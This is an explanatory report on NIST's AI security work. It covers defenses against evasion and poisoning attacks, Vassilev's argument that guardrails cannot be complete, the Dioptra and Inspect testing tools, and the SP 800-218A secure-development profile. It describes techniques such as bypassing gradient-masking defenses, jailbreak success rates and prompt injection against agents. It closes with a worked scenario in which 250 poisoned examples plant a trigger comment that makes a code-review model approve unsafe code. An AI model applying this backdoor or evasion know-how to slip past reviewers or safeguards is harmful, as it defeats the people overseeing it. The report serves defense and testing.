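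The comparison slightly overstates cryptography's guarantees, because most everyday encryption relies on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem takes too long to solve. But cryptographers can name the assumption and calculate how much work the best known attack would take, while a developer with a new filter against jailbreaks usually can't do either.

In the abstract of the November 2026 draft, Hamin and four co-authors describe their aim in the same words as in 2025, except that they write "SI" instead of "AI". They offer methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks, a more modest aim than preventing them.

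### Defenses that work against known attacks

Researchers have proposed many ways to stop evasion attacks, and other researchers have defeated most of them. Hamin and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner, who got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and co-authors, who got past 13 defenses. Detecting altered inputs turned out to be as hard as building a model that resists them, so developers gain little by switching from one approach to the other.

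Some of the failed defenses only hid the information that attackers use. An attacker who has a copy of a model can calculate its gradient, which shows how each small change to an input would affect the model's error. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value before the image reaches the model. Most tiny changes then have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attack that follows it fails. But the attacker can treat the rounding step as if it were smooth, calculate an approximate gradient and use it to find changes that still cause the model to make errors.

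A developer who ran only the standard attack would have concluded that the defense worked. Tramèr and co-authors therefore recommend adaptive attacks, in which the tester studies the defense and designs an attack against it. A successful adaptive attack shows that the defense is weak, but a failed one does not show that it is strong, because the tester may not have found the right attack.

Defenses against poisoning have similar gaps. One method searches a trained image model for the hidden trigger of a backdoor, on the assumption that the trigger is always in the same place. Attackers have since built backdoors whose triggers move around the image. Another method removes unusual examples from the training data. It works better when the attacker has planted many examples than when they have planted a few subtle ones, so an attacker can accept a less effective attack for a better chance of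 escaping notice.

A developer can usually detect availability poisoning because the model's accuracy falls, but perhaps only after paying to train it. Targeted poisoning is much harder to stop, and researchers have proved that some targeted attacks that affect a whole subgroup of inputs are impossible to defend against.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Hamin and colleagues say adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification have held up better than other kinds of defense against evasion.

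In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each training example *x* with correct answer *y*, a program looks for the change *d*, no larger than a limit *e*, that causes the largest error. The developer then trains the model to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, the aim is to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

max over ‖*d*‖ ≤ *e* of error(*f*(*x* + *d*), *y*)

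In practice, the program can only approximate the maximum. Someone with a better search method may find a change that still fools the model, so adversarial training provides no guarantee. Stronger attacks during training produce a more resilient model but take more computing power. If the program needs ten steps to find each change, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, training takes about 11 times as much computation as it would without the attacks.

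Adversarial training also usually makes the model less accurate on normal inputs. Suppose an ordinary model correctly classifies 95% of normal images but none of the images an attacker has altered, while an adversarially trained model correctly classifies 87% of normal images and 50% of altered ones. The second model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 14% of images are altered. If a mistake on an altered image does ten times as much damage as a mistake on a normal one, the second model is better once more than about 1.6% of images are altered. NIST can't choose between the models for everyone, because the answer depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do.

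### Guarantees against small changes

Randomized smoothing does provide a guarantee. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*, the leading answer has probability *p*A and the runner-up has probability *p*B. Then no change to the input smaller than the following radius can alter the system's answer:

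*R* = (*s*/2) × (*F*(*p*A) − *F*(*p*B))

*F* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, *F*(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below a point 1.28 standard deviations above its average. The formula measures the size of a change by ordinary (ℓ₂) distance.

An attacker who changes the input by a distance *r* shifts all the noisy copies by *r*/*s* standard deviations. In the worst case, this lowers *F* for the leading answer by *r*/*s* and raises it for the runner-up by the same amount, so the two answers become equally likely when *r* reaches *R*. With *s* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. A change of 0.3 could at worst reduce the leading answer to about 75% and raise the runner-up to about 25%, so the system would still give the same answer.

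A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has about 150,000 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, adding 0.0017 to all of them exceeds the radius, although nobody would see the difference. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels, only 0.2% of the picture, and changes each of their values by 0.5 produces a change of size 8.7, more than 13 times the radius.

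More noise would increase the radius if *p*A and *p*B stayed the same, but noise makes images harder to recognize. If doubling *s* to 1 reduced *p*A to 0.7 and raised *p*B to 0.3, the radius would shrink to about 0.52. The system also has to estimate these probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so each guarantee requires many runs of the model and has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same, so if the system misclassified the original image, it will misclassify the altered one too.

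Formal verification analyzes a network's calculations to prove that no change to the input within a set limit can alter its answer. This is easy for the stop-sign classifier in the previous section. Changes of at most 0.02 per pixel can move its total by at most 2, so they can't alter the answer for any image that scores above 2. In a deep network, the possible errors from one layer feed into the next, which makes the calculation much harder. Hamin and colleagues report that researchers have extended verification to larger networks, but it still takes a lot of computation, scales poorly and works only with certain mathematical operations.

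Guarantees based on distance don't help much with jailbreaks. They cover only small numerical changes to an input, and rewording a request or putting it in a story is not a small numerical change.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record in the training data. To achieve it, the developer adds carefully chosen randomness to the training process. In its strictest form, called pure differential privacy, the process must meet this condition for every possible result and every pair of datasets that differ in one record:

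P(result with the record) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result without the record)

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number the developer chooses. A smaller ε gives more privacy. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that the record was in the training data by at most *e*^ε. An attacker who starts out 50% confident has odds of 1 to 1. With ε = 1, those odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 1, which is a confidence of 2.718/3.718, or about 73%.

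| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |

Unlike most defenses in the taxonomy, differential privacy works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. But a developer who chose ε = 5 to keep the model accurate could still advertise differential privacy, although the guarantee would mean very little. The protection also weakens when several models are trained on the same data or when one person has several records in it. Two models trained with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 2, and if just one model is trained with ε = 1, a person with five records gets only the protection of ε = 5.

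Differential privacy's guarantee covers individual records, so an attacker may still learn the share of patients with a certain disease, copy the model or extract its system prompt. Hamin and colleagues also mention differential privacy as a defense against targeted poisoning, since it limits how much any one planted example can influence the model. With ε = 1, one example can make a particular outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. With ten examples, the limit rises to about 22,000 times, which is too high to be useful. The added randomness can also reduce accuracy, so the developer faces a similar trade-off to the one in adversarial training.

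### Vassilev's argument that no guardrails are complete

The guarantees above cover particular attacks on particular kinds of models. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) set out to prove the much broader claim that no set of guardrails, including filters, policies, technical controls and monitoring, can stop every harmful prompt. The journal version, Vassilev (2026), appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

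The 2025 preprint defines alignment narrowly. A system is aligned with its operator's policy if it processes acceptable prompts and blocks the rest, and it is secure if attackers can't make it do otherwise. Vassilev represents guardrails as a checker, C(T, *p*), which returns 1 only if the statement T is true and *p* is a proof of T that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that, for any checker, there is a true statement T related to the policy for which no proof will make the checker return 1.

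The proof starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length:

1. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by putting a harmless sentence in front of it.
2. Choose a whole number *n*. For a blocked prompt *x*, let T be the statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is of length > *n*".
3. There are only finitely many algorithms of length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T must be true for infinitely many blocked prompts.
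4. Write a search program that goes through every blocked prompt and every possible proof, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of T.
5. This program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If the fixed part is a million bits long and *n* is a billion, the program has about 1,000,030 bits, far fewer than *n*.
6. If the program ever output a prompt, a short algorithm would have produced something that only long algorithms can produce. That is a contradiction, so the program never finds a proof, even though T is true for infinitely many prompts.

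Vassilev adapted this argument from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who published a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem in 1974. Gödel had shown in 1931 that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy", but this does not follow from the proof. The statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of the algorithms that output *x*, and a filter can block *x* without using this length. The prompts in the proof also come from Γ, so the policy blocks them by definition. Earlier in the preprint, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of T, the statement that *x* is a prompt the policy prohibits, but the proof doesn't use it.

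The theorem applies even to a system that refuses every prompt, because its set of blocked prompts is infinite. There are true statements about those prompts that the system's checker can't prove, yet no prompt can get harmful information out of it. That system is useless, but a bank's assistant that answers ten fixed questions with prewritten text would be almost as safe and might be useful. To reach Vassilev's conclusion, the proof would need a further assumption about how many different requests the system has to answer.

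An older result in computer science shows that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will ever perform a particular action. If users can submit programs of any length, a filter that has to judge what those programs will do must therefore sometimes be wrong. But it can be designed so that its only mistakes are refusing programs it should allow.

#### Systems with a maximum prompt length

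Real models accept only a limited amount of text at once, so the number of possible prompts is finite and the first step of the proof fails. Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for these models, in which T may be false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker can't prove T, but the theorem requires T to be true.

The second version also has trouble with large guardrails. Any prompt can be output by a program that contains it, so T can be true only if *n* is no larger than roughly the length of the longest prompt. The search program has to contain the checker and still be shorter than *n*. A model with a limit of a million tokens accepts prompts of up to about 4 million characters, or 32 million bits. If the guardrail is another model with a billion parameters of eight bits each, the search program is about 250 times longer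 than the longest prompt, so there is no contradiction.

Vassilev argues more convincingly that developers of real systems can't test every prompt, since even 100 letters and spaces can form about 10¹⁴³ strings. They have to rely on general rules and samples, which together may still miss some harmful prompts.

The preprint also extends the theorem from harmful prompts to truths in general, including scientific ones. This is closer to what Chaitin proved, at least for the ideal system. Vassilev stresses that AI may still prove things people have not, but there will always be truths it can't prove, just as there are for humans. The journal version's abstract keeps the claim about limits on security and reasoning but no longer describes the work as an extension of Gödel's theorem.

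### How hard the prompts are to find

Even if every system has a prompt that defeats it, the danger depends on how much it costs to find one. Suppose each attempt costs a tenth of a cent. If one in a trillion of an attacker's prompts works, finding a working prompt costs about $1 billion on average. With a method that works once in 10,000 attempts, it costs about $10. Vassilev's theorem holds in both cases, and Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find such a prompt.

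Evidence from current systems suggests that successful attacks take little effort to find. Vassilev cites a large public competition in 2025 in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a nearly perfect success rate. A competition is a harder test than a fixed list of old jailbreaks because people can learn from each failure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, dated October 2026, reports that its testers triggered the safeguards on four widely used AI platforms in spring 2026 but got past them in every case. These results give stronger reasons than the theorem does to distrust today's guardrails, though they don't show that future guardrails must fail as easily.

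Ambiguous language is one reason the guardrails fail. Vassilev gives the example "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks". The person asking might want a history of past attacks, an academic discussion or instructions for a theft, and it's impossible to tell which from the words alone. Giving a filter more context helps, but only until attackers start inventing that context.

### Monitoring and updating

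In June 2026, NIST interpreted the paper as support for a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach, rather than installing guardrails once and assuming they will last. Under this approach, red teams keep looking for new prompts that get past the guardrails, developers keep updating the guardrails to block those prompts, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

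Vassilev told the agency that the aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. For example, if finding a working prompt costs an attacker $20,000 and using it earns $500 a day, the company needs to find and block the prompt within 40 days to make the attack unprofitable. The attacker would lose $13,000 if the company took two weeks, but would make a $30,000 profit if it took 100 days.

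That deadline is much shorter if attackers share prompts. If ten groups use the same prompt and each gains $500 a day, together they break even after four days. Vassilev warned that once attackers exploit a weakness in one company's system, they usually soon exploit it in others. Companies would therefore benefit from quickly telling one another about new attacks, since a company that updates only after an attack on its own system may be too late.

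The advice to keep updating guardrails makes sense whether or not the proof is complete, since security teams already maintain ordinary software this way. If Vassilev's conclusion is right, though, attackers can also get around each new set of guardrails, so an update only forces them to start searching again. Updates still help if the search takes longer than the time between them, but they help less if attackers automate the search.

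Updates also make the system less useful to legitimate users. If a company adds a rule every week, and each rule wrongly blocks another 0.05% of the harmless requests that used to get through, then after a year the guardrails will refuse about 2.6% of those requests. A company that only ever adds rules gradually moves toward a system that refuses everything. It therefore needs to test each update on normal requests as well as attacks, and remove rules that no longer help.

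The developer of an open-weight model gives up control of it, and so can't monitor or update the copies other people run. Those people can add their own guardrails to protect against outside attackers, but these don't stop someone who wants to misuse their own copy.

Limiting the damage may be the most dependable part of NIST's advice, because it doesn't require anyone to recognize a malicious prompt. The assistant in the previous section could not have sent the employee's emails to the attacker if the company had not given it permission to send email. Ordinary access controls enforce this limit, and a developer can check them much more thoroughly than a model's behavior. But a developer can withhold only the permissions that the assistant doesn't need, and an assistant that answers email needs permission to send it, which an attacker could exploit.

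## Dioptra, the software for testing models under attack

Most defenses come without proof that they work, so developers have to test them. Dioptra is NIST's free software for running these tests. A user measures a model's performance without an attack, then under one, then under the same attack with a defense in place. The results show how much the attack lowers performance and how much of that loss the defense recovers.

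A single test of this kind doesn't need a special platform, but a thorough comparison requires many tests. *Motivation*, NIST's explanation of why it built Dioptra, describes a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defenses, model designs and datasets. Five attacks, four defenses, three models and three datasets make 180 combinations, and trying each attack at three strengths makes 540. NIST notes that researchers have mostly tested defenses under a narrow range of conditions, so a defense that did well in one study may fail with another model or dataset. Dioptra lets users change one part of an experiment while keeping the rest the same.

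### A project older than the order

NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, built Dioptra with staff from MITRE, the nonprofit that also runs ATLAS. The work began more than two years before President Biden's order asking NIST to help provide test environments. *Making Sense of the Landscape of Attacks and Defenses Against AI*, a 2021 RSA Conference talk, presented Dioptra as the "Securing AI Lab". NIST's record of the first documentation, *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* by Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021), dates from June of that year.

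Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, showed the first version of Dioptra to a federal advisory board in July 2022. According to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022), NIST recommended that users first write down their assumptions about the threats and about how they would deploy the model, then pick the relevant attacks, build experiments and choose metrics for the most important risks. NIST also suggested asking whether the product needed machine learning at all.

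SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports that, according to a NIST spokesperson, open-source development started in 2022 and the software stayed in pre-release until 26 July 2024. During that period NIST warned users that it lacked "a robust security model for deployment within an enterprise". Version 1.0.0 added a web interface, user accounts and a record of where every element of an experiment came from. NIST had therefore started work on Dioptra before the order, which gave it a reason and a deadline to release the software.

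### How an experiment runs

Dioptra supplies the machinery for organizing tests, and the user supplies the code that performs them. NIST's *Workflow Architecture* sets out five steps:

1. Write functions in Python, a programming language. Each function does one task, such as preparing images, training a model or altering images to fool it.
2. Register the functions in a *plugin*, which stores them for reuse.
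3. Link the tasks into an *entrypoint*, a workflow that sets their order and the settings a user can change.
4. Create an *experiment* and attach the entrypoint to it.
5. Run a *job*, which is one run of the entrypoint with particular settings.

In a test of an image classifier, one entrypoint might prepare a dataset, train the model and save it. Another might load test images, search for changes that fool the model, and save the altered images. A third could then measure the model's accuracy on the original and altered images. To try a stronger attack, the user changes a setting and submits another job, without editing the code.

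Each input and output has a declared type, such as a whole number, a table of data or a model. Before a job runs, Dioptra checks that the types match. NIST gives the example of a task that expects a table but would receive text. Without this check, a job could spend several hours training a model before reaching the faulty task.

The job then joins a queue. A *worker* picks it up, according to NIST's *Architecture Overview*. A worker is a container, an isolated package with all the software the job needs. It runs the tasks and stores the metrics and any output files, which NIST calls *artifacts*. Dioptra can run on one laptop or on several machines, with the heaviest calculations on those that have graphics processors.

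### Numbers from an experiment

In one example from Armory, a different platform for testing models under attack, the model classifies aerial photographs into 45 types of scene. It was right 93% of the time on ordinary images, but only 6% of the time when the testers added the same pattern of small changes to every image. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. A visible patch reduced accuracy to 23%. As a defense, the testers compressed each image before classification, which can remove small changes. This lowered accuracy on ordinary images only slightly, to 92%.

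Armory's testers made the altered images using the undefended model and then showed them to the defended one, so the test did not include an adaptive attack. To illustrate how much this can matter, suppose a city is choosing a defense for cameras that read road signs and tests each option on 1,000 images (all figures in this example are invented).

| Accuracy in the invented test | No attack | Noise made for the undefended model | Noise made for the model under test | Sticker on the sign |
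|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 94% | 12% | 12% | 30% |
| Image compression | 91% | 84% | 25% | 32% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 82% | 52% | 38% |

The noise costs the undefended model 94 − 12 = 82 percentage points. The share that a defense restores is

(accuracy under attack with the defense − accuracy under attack without it) / points lost to the attack

When the noise is designed for the undefended model, compression restores (84 − 12)/82, or 88%, of the lost accuracy, and adversarial training restores 85%. With 1,000 images, the margin of error on the difference is about three points, so the city can't tell which is better. It might choose compression, which is cheaper and reduces normal accuracy less. But when the attacker designs the noise for the defended model, compression restores only 16% of the loss and adversarial training restores 49%. Neither defense restores more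 than an eighth of the loss against stickers.

If the city had run only the first attack, it would have bought the wrong defense because that defense scored well. Dioptra makes the first attack easy to run because a user can save one set of altered images as an artifact and load it for every defense. Making new images for each defense takes more computing time and sometimes new attack code.

### Why the record matters

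Suppose a vendor advertises 84% accuracy under attack and the city measures 25%. Both figures in the invented test are correct, but nobody can reconcile them without knowing which model the noise was made for. Results can also change with the strength of the attack, the choice of test images, the random numbers used in training and the way a program resizes pictures.

Dioptra keeps this information automatically. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, the description that accompanies version 1.1.0, the software saves snapshots of the resources in each experiment and a full history of experiments and their inputs. Someone with access to the vendor's record could see the difference, repeat the job and then change one setting at a time. Researchers often keep such notes by hand, but they can easily forget a setting that seemed unimportant when the test ran.

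Even with the record, a vendor can run twenty versions of a test and share only the most flattering one. A buyer would need the whole history to notice this, or would have to run the tests itself. NIST lists buyers who test before a purchase among Dioptra's intended users, along with developers who test their own models, auditors, researchers, contest organizers and red teams. For a white-box attack, though, the buyer needs a copy of the model, which the vendor may refuse to provide.

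### Which attacks and models it suits

NIST's explanation of Dioptra divides attacks on predictive systems into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Some are harder than others to compare in a table of accuracy scores. A tester can try hundreds of evasion attacks on one finished model, but has to train a new model for each version of a poisoning attack. Testing three amounts of poisoned data five times each, to average out chance, takes 15 training runs. Privacy attacks may not change accuracy. The road-sign model could score 94% while an attacker works out which photographs were in its training data, so the tester has to record how often the attacker guesses correctly.

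SC Media reported that NIST first built Dioptra for image classifiers and that users could adapt it to other models, such as speech recognition. Language models are further from that original use. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models*, NIST presented its July 2024 release as help with the risks of generative AI and dual-use foundation models, but no heading in NIST's *Dioptra 1.1.0 documentation* mentions language models or agents.

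A task in Dioptra can be almost any Python function, so a user could write one that sends prompts to a chatbot and another that grades the replies. The user would have to find the jailbreaks, decide what counts as a harmful answer and send each prompt several times, since a chatbot may refuse it once and comply the next time.

Dioptra would be harder to use with an agent, because a Dioptra workflow runs tasks in a fixed order, whereas an agent chooses its next step as it goes. The simplest solution would be to put the agent's whole run inside one task, along with a simulated inbox or website to attack it through. But Dioptra would then record only the task's inputs and outputs, and the user's own code would have to log the steps in between, where a prompt injection takes effect. This limitation is becoming more of a problem for NIST, whose November 2026 draft of the attack taxonomy concentrates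 on agents.

### The skill and equipment it takes

NIST hoped that small and medium-sized businesses would use Dioptra to check developers' claims. NIST's tutorial for beginners, *Running Hello World*, takes several steps to print one line of text. The user pastes in a Python function, registers it, describes the workflow in another format, YAML, attaches a queue whose name must exactly match a worker's, creates an experiment, submits a job and reads the log. Someone who isn't a programmer can do all this by following the instructions, as SC Media pointed out about the demonstrations. Testing a purchased model against a suitable attack is harder, because the user has to judge which attack is suitable and whether a failed attack means that the model is strong or that the code is wrong.

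AI may lower this barrier. In a NIST privacy contest in 2025, one entrant used an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to create an attack model that NCCoE's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) called "highly successful". A small business could likewise ask a current, far stronger model to write its plugins, though it would still need someone who could tell a good test from a bad one.

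Equipment is a further cost. NIST warns that running Dioptra on a laptop imposes strong limits, and SC Media reported that the agency had officially tested the software on a server with four graphics processors. If each of the 540 jobs in the earlier count took 20 minutes on one processor, all of them would take 180 hours, or 45 hours with four processors running in parallel.

Organizations that share a Dioptra installation have to trust one another. NIST advertises sharing as a feature, but its description of version 1.1.0 still lists access controls as "coming soon". A laboratory with confidential models would probably want a separate installation for each team, particularly because users can submit their own code.

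### Activity in 2026

Development has continued since the order was revoked. Versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 were uploaded to PyPI, the public index from which Python users install software, on 17 January 2026 (PyPI, 2026). Version 1.1.0 followed on 19 February and was still the newest there in May. It lets users download the containers ready-made instead of building them themselves, as 1.0.0 required.

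NIST also changed its description of Dioptra's purpose. For version 1.0.0, it wrote that the software could assess and track "identified AI risks". For version 1.1.0, it replaced "risks" with "potential benefits and negative consequences" but kept the same list of intended uses.

The newest application is genomics. MITRE's Keith Manville presented Dioptra at an NCCoE webinar on protecting genetic data on 9 June 2026, and the project's roadmap includes testing the platform with genomic models. The 2025 privacy contest, also covered in the webinar, shows why such tests would be useful. The organizers, who used separate software, trained models on soybean and dog DNA with differential privacy. To keep nearly all of the models at least 70% accurate on their own training data, they had to set ε to 5 or more for soybeans and 20 or more for dogs. Under the strictest form of differential privacy,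 ε = 20 lets an attacker's odds grow by a factor of about 485 million, so the guarantee is worthless in practice and the only way to learn how much such a model reveals is to attack it.

There is little evidence that anyone outside NIST and MITRE has used Dioptra. The OECD lists it in its international catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI (*Dioptra*), but a listing doesn't show that anyone has run the software. Companies might use it privately, since anyone can download it without telling NIST.

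### Dioptra and Inspect

Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute released as open-source software in May 2024, is a more natural starting point than Dioptra for testing a chatbot or an agent. An Inspect test combines a set of questions or tasks, a *solver* that gives them to the model and a *scorer* that grades the results. Inspect supports tools and isolated computer environments, so it can test whether an agent can fix a program or break into a network.

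Inspect is usually used to measure what a model can do, while Dioptra is used to measure how well a model keeps working when someone interferes with it. A bank might use Inspect to test whether an assistant can handle customers' requests, and Dioptra to test whether criminals can fool the classifier that looks for forged checks. The two uses can overlap, because a set of jailbreaks can serve as the tasks in an Inspect test. Inspect is the closer fit for the misuse tests in AI 800-1, which mostly measure what a language model can do and whether its refusals hold, although Dioptra is the one NIST released alongside that guidance.

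## Secure development practices for generative AI

Dioptra and Inspect test models after they are built. NIST's SP 800-218A covers the earlier work of collecting data, training a model and building software around it. It supplements the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), NIST's framework for all kinds of software, and Booth and colleagues say it should not be used without the SSDF.

### Four groups of practices

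The supplement builds on *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, by Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022). The SSDF has four groups of practices:

- *Prepare the Organization* (PO): set security requirements, assign roles, train staff, and secure the tools and computers that developers use.
- *Protect the Software* (PS): guard code against theft and tampering, let customers verify what they receive, and archive each release.
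- *Produce Well-Secured Software* (PW): design, write, review and test the software with attacks in mind.
- *Respond to Vulnerabilities* (RV): find flaws that remain after release, fix them and deal with their causes.

Each practice consists of tasks that describe results rather than techniques. Under task PS.1.1, for instance, a company stores its code so that only the people and programs that need it can access it, but the company chooses how. NIST expects organizations to choose practices according to risk, cost and feasibility rather than treat the SSDF as a checklist.

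AI doesn't fit this framework perfectly, because a model's behavior depends on its training data as well as its code. A company could protect all its code and still produce a dangerous model if an attacker altered the data. A programmer also can't read a model's weights to see what it will do. Version 1.1 has no tasks specifically for training data or weights, so NIST added some.

### How the AI profile works

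SP 800-218A is what NIST calls a Community Profile, a version of the SSDF with additions for one particular use. Its table lists 48 tasks, of which 42 come from SSDF version 1.1 (three with changed wording) and six are new.

Each task has a priority and usually some advice specific to AI. The advice is divided into recommendations (R), which an organization should follow; considerations (C), which it should think about; and notes (N), which only give information. Each item's reference number includes its letter, so PS.1.3.R4 is the fourth recommendation under task PS.1.3. A final column cites related parts of the AI RMF, the OWASP list and NIST's attack taxonomy.

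The profile rates 21 tasks as high priority, 22 as medium and five as low. With so many high-priority tasks, the ratings do little to help a small company decide where to start. NIST presents the ratings only as a starting point for an organization to set its own priorities. Ten tasks have no AI-specific advice, so readers have to consult the SSDF for those.

NIST wrote the profile for three audiences. *Model producers* develop their own generative models, *system producers* build software that uses a model, and *acquirers* buy products or services that contain AI. A hospital buying a chatbot, for example, could use the task numbers to ask a vendor what it checked. Booth and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in writing on who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its part. A company that trains an open-weight model further and sells the result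 as part of a product has more than one role, so it can't leave all the work on the model to the original developer.

### Protecting data, weights and training systems

Under the new task PS.1.2, a developer protects the data it uses to train, test, fine-tune and align a model. Alignment data shapes the model's behavior, for example by showing it which requests to refuse. Booth and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring the data's integrity (whether anyone has changed it) and, if the data isn't public, its confidentiality. Test data needs protection because an intruder who edited it could hide a flaw in the model.

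PS.1.3, also new, deals with weights and configuration settings. The developer keeps them separate from the data, limits who can access them and adds protections in proportion to the risk. These can include encryption, approval by more than one person, and "air-gapped" computers that have no connection to other networks. AI 800-1 covers whether the theft of a model would matter enough to justify such measures, while the profile describes the measures in more detail.

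A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a company can detect tampering by recalculating the hash. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. Both matter for open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights but still need users to receive the model they trained. Under PS.2.1, the developer gives customers the hashes or signatures to check that they have.

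The profile gives stronger advice on access to weights. Under PS.1.1.R4, staff should have only indirect access, for example by sending requests to a model whose file they cannot open or copy. PS.1.1.C1 lists preventing all human access as an option to consider. Booth and colleagues also recommend storing reward models separately. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so an attacker who altered it could change what the other model learns without touching its training data.

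PO.5.1 and the new PO.5.3 protect development environments. The developer separates these environments from one another as far as possible and gives each part of the training process only the permissions it needs. The developer also watches for unexpected changes to models and for passwords stored in plain text. Monitoring tools should raise an alert when activity involving a model passes a risk threshold that the developer sets.

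### Checking where data and models came from

Protecting a dataset does little good if the data was already bad when it arrived. PW.3, the only entirely new practice in the profile, addresses this with three tasks.

In PW.3.1, the developer checks data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity (examples that are too alike) and tampering before using it. Suggested methods include automated searches for unusual examples, filtering, fact-checking and human inspection. In PW.3.2, the developer records where the data came from, when known, and lists any data of unknown origin. If a source later turns out to be compromised, the developer can find out which models used it, though these records don't make data of unknown origin safe.

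Under PW.3.3, developers add adversarial samples, such as deliberately altered inputs, to the training and test data. Careless use of these samples could damage the model, so Booth and colleagues recommend testing them and controlling how developers use them.

Under PS.3.2, the developer keeps similar records for models, tracking each model's components and derivatives, including the software libraries and training pipelines behind it. If the developer trained a model on medical records or payment data, it should consider whether to limit model access to people who may already see that data. Restricting access limits who can attempt a privacy attack.

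Task PW.4.4 is for companies that use other people's models and datasets. They verify the integrity, origin and security of what they acquire, then scan and test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content.

These records will often have gaps. Programmers can track source code precisely and rebuild a program from it, but a model's final weights emerge only from training, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge limits on tracking every stage of that process. They advise developers to follow secure practices where they can and document what those practices don't cover.

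### Testing models and repairing flaws

Under PW.7.2, the developer scans models for malware, backdoors and other security problems. PW.8.1 lists several kinds of test, including red-teaming and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. Under PW.8.2, the developer retests a model after retraining it or adding a data source.

The profile also covers malicious model files, which NIST later left out of its attack taxonomy. PW.6.1.C1 suggests choosing safer ways to store models. The profile gives PW.6.1 low priority but gives high priority to scanning models for malware under PW.7.2.

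Users and researchers may still find flaws after release. Under RV.1.3, the developer includes models in its policy for receiving and handling vulnerability reports. Responding to these reports can be harder than for ordinary software, because removing a flaw from a model may mean retraining it, while a software bug can sometimes be fixed by changing a few lines. RV.2.2 therefore calls for criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. Booth and colleagues also suggest preparing to continue the work without the model.

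The profile names such jobs but gives little guidance on how to do them. The SSDF gives examples of how to carry out each task, but the profile adds none for AI. For instance, PW.7.2 recommends scanning for backdoors but doesn't specify which method to use or how far to trust a clean result. NIST was considering adding a column of examples in a future version.

### A tampered dataset

Suppose a software company fine-tunes an open-weight model to review changes to its code and block unsafe ones. It uses a public dataset of 50,000 code changes, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". An attacker has taken over the dataset publisher's account and altered 250 examples so that each contains unsafe code, the same innocent-looking comment, and the label "safe". The model may learn to approve any code that contains the comment, while working normally on everything else.

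| Step | Main tasks | What the company should do | How the attack could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the dataset | PW.4.4 | Verify its integrity and origin | The attacker posts a matching hash from the publisher's account |
| Prepare the data | PW.3.1, PW.3.2 | Look for tampering and record the source | The altered examples are rare and resemble labeling mistakes |
| Store the data | PS.1.2 | Monitor it for changes | The attacker changed it before it arrived |
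| Train the model | PO.5.1, PO.5.3 | Watch for suspicious activity | Training on bad data looks like normal training |
| Test the model | PW.7.2, PW.8.2 | Scan for backdoors and run tests | No test contains the comment |
| Respond to a report | RV.1.1, RV.2.2, RV.3.1 | Investigate, withdraw the model and find the cause | The attacker may already have used the backdoor |

The company should be able to catch the attack at the first two steps. A hash would reveal the tampering if the attacker had altered only a copy on another website, but here the attacker controls the original. If the company had kept an earlier version of the dataset, it could compare the two versions and find all 250 changes.

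Otherwise it has to search for the altered examples. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen examples, the chance that at least one is altered is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. If the attacker had altered only 50 examples, the chance would be about 26%, and the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 to raise it to 95%. Even then, the reviewer would have to recognize a wrong label as part of an attack. An ordinary code scanner could do better by checking every example labeled "safe", although the attacker could choose flaws that the scanner misses.

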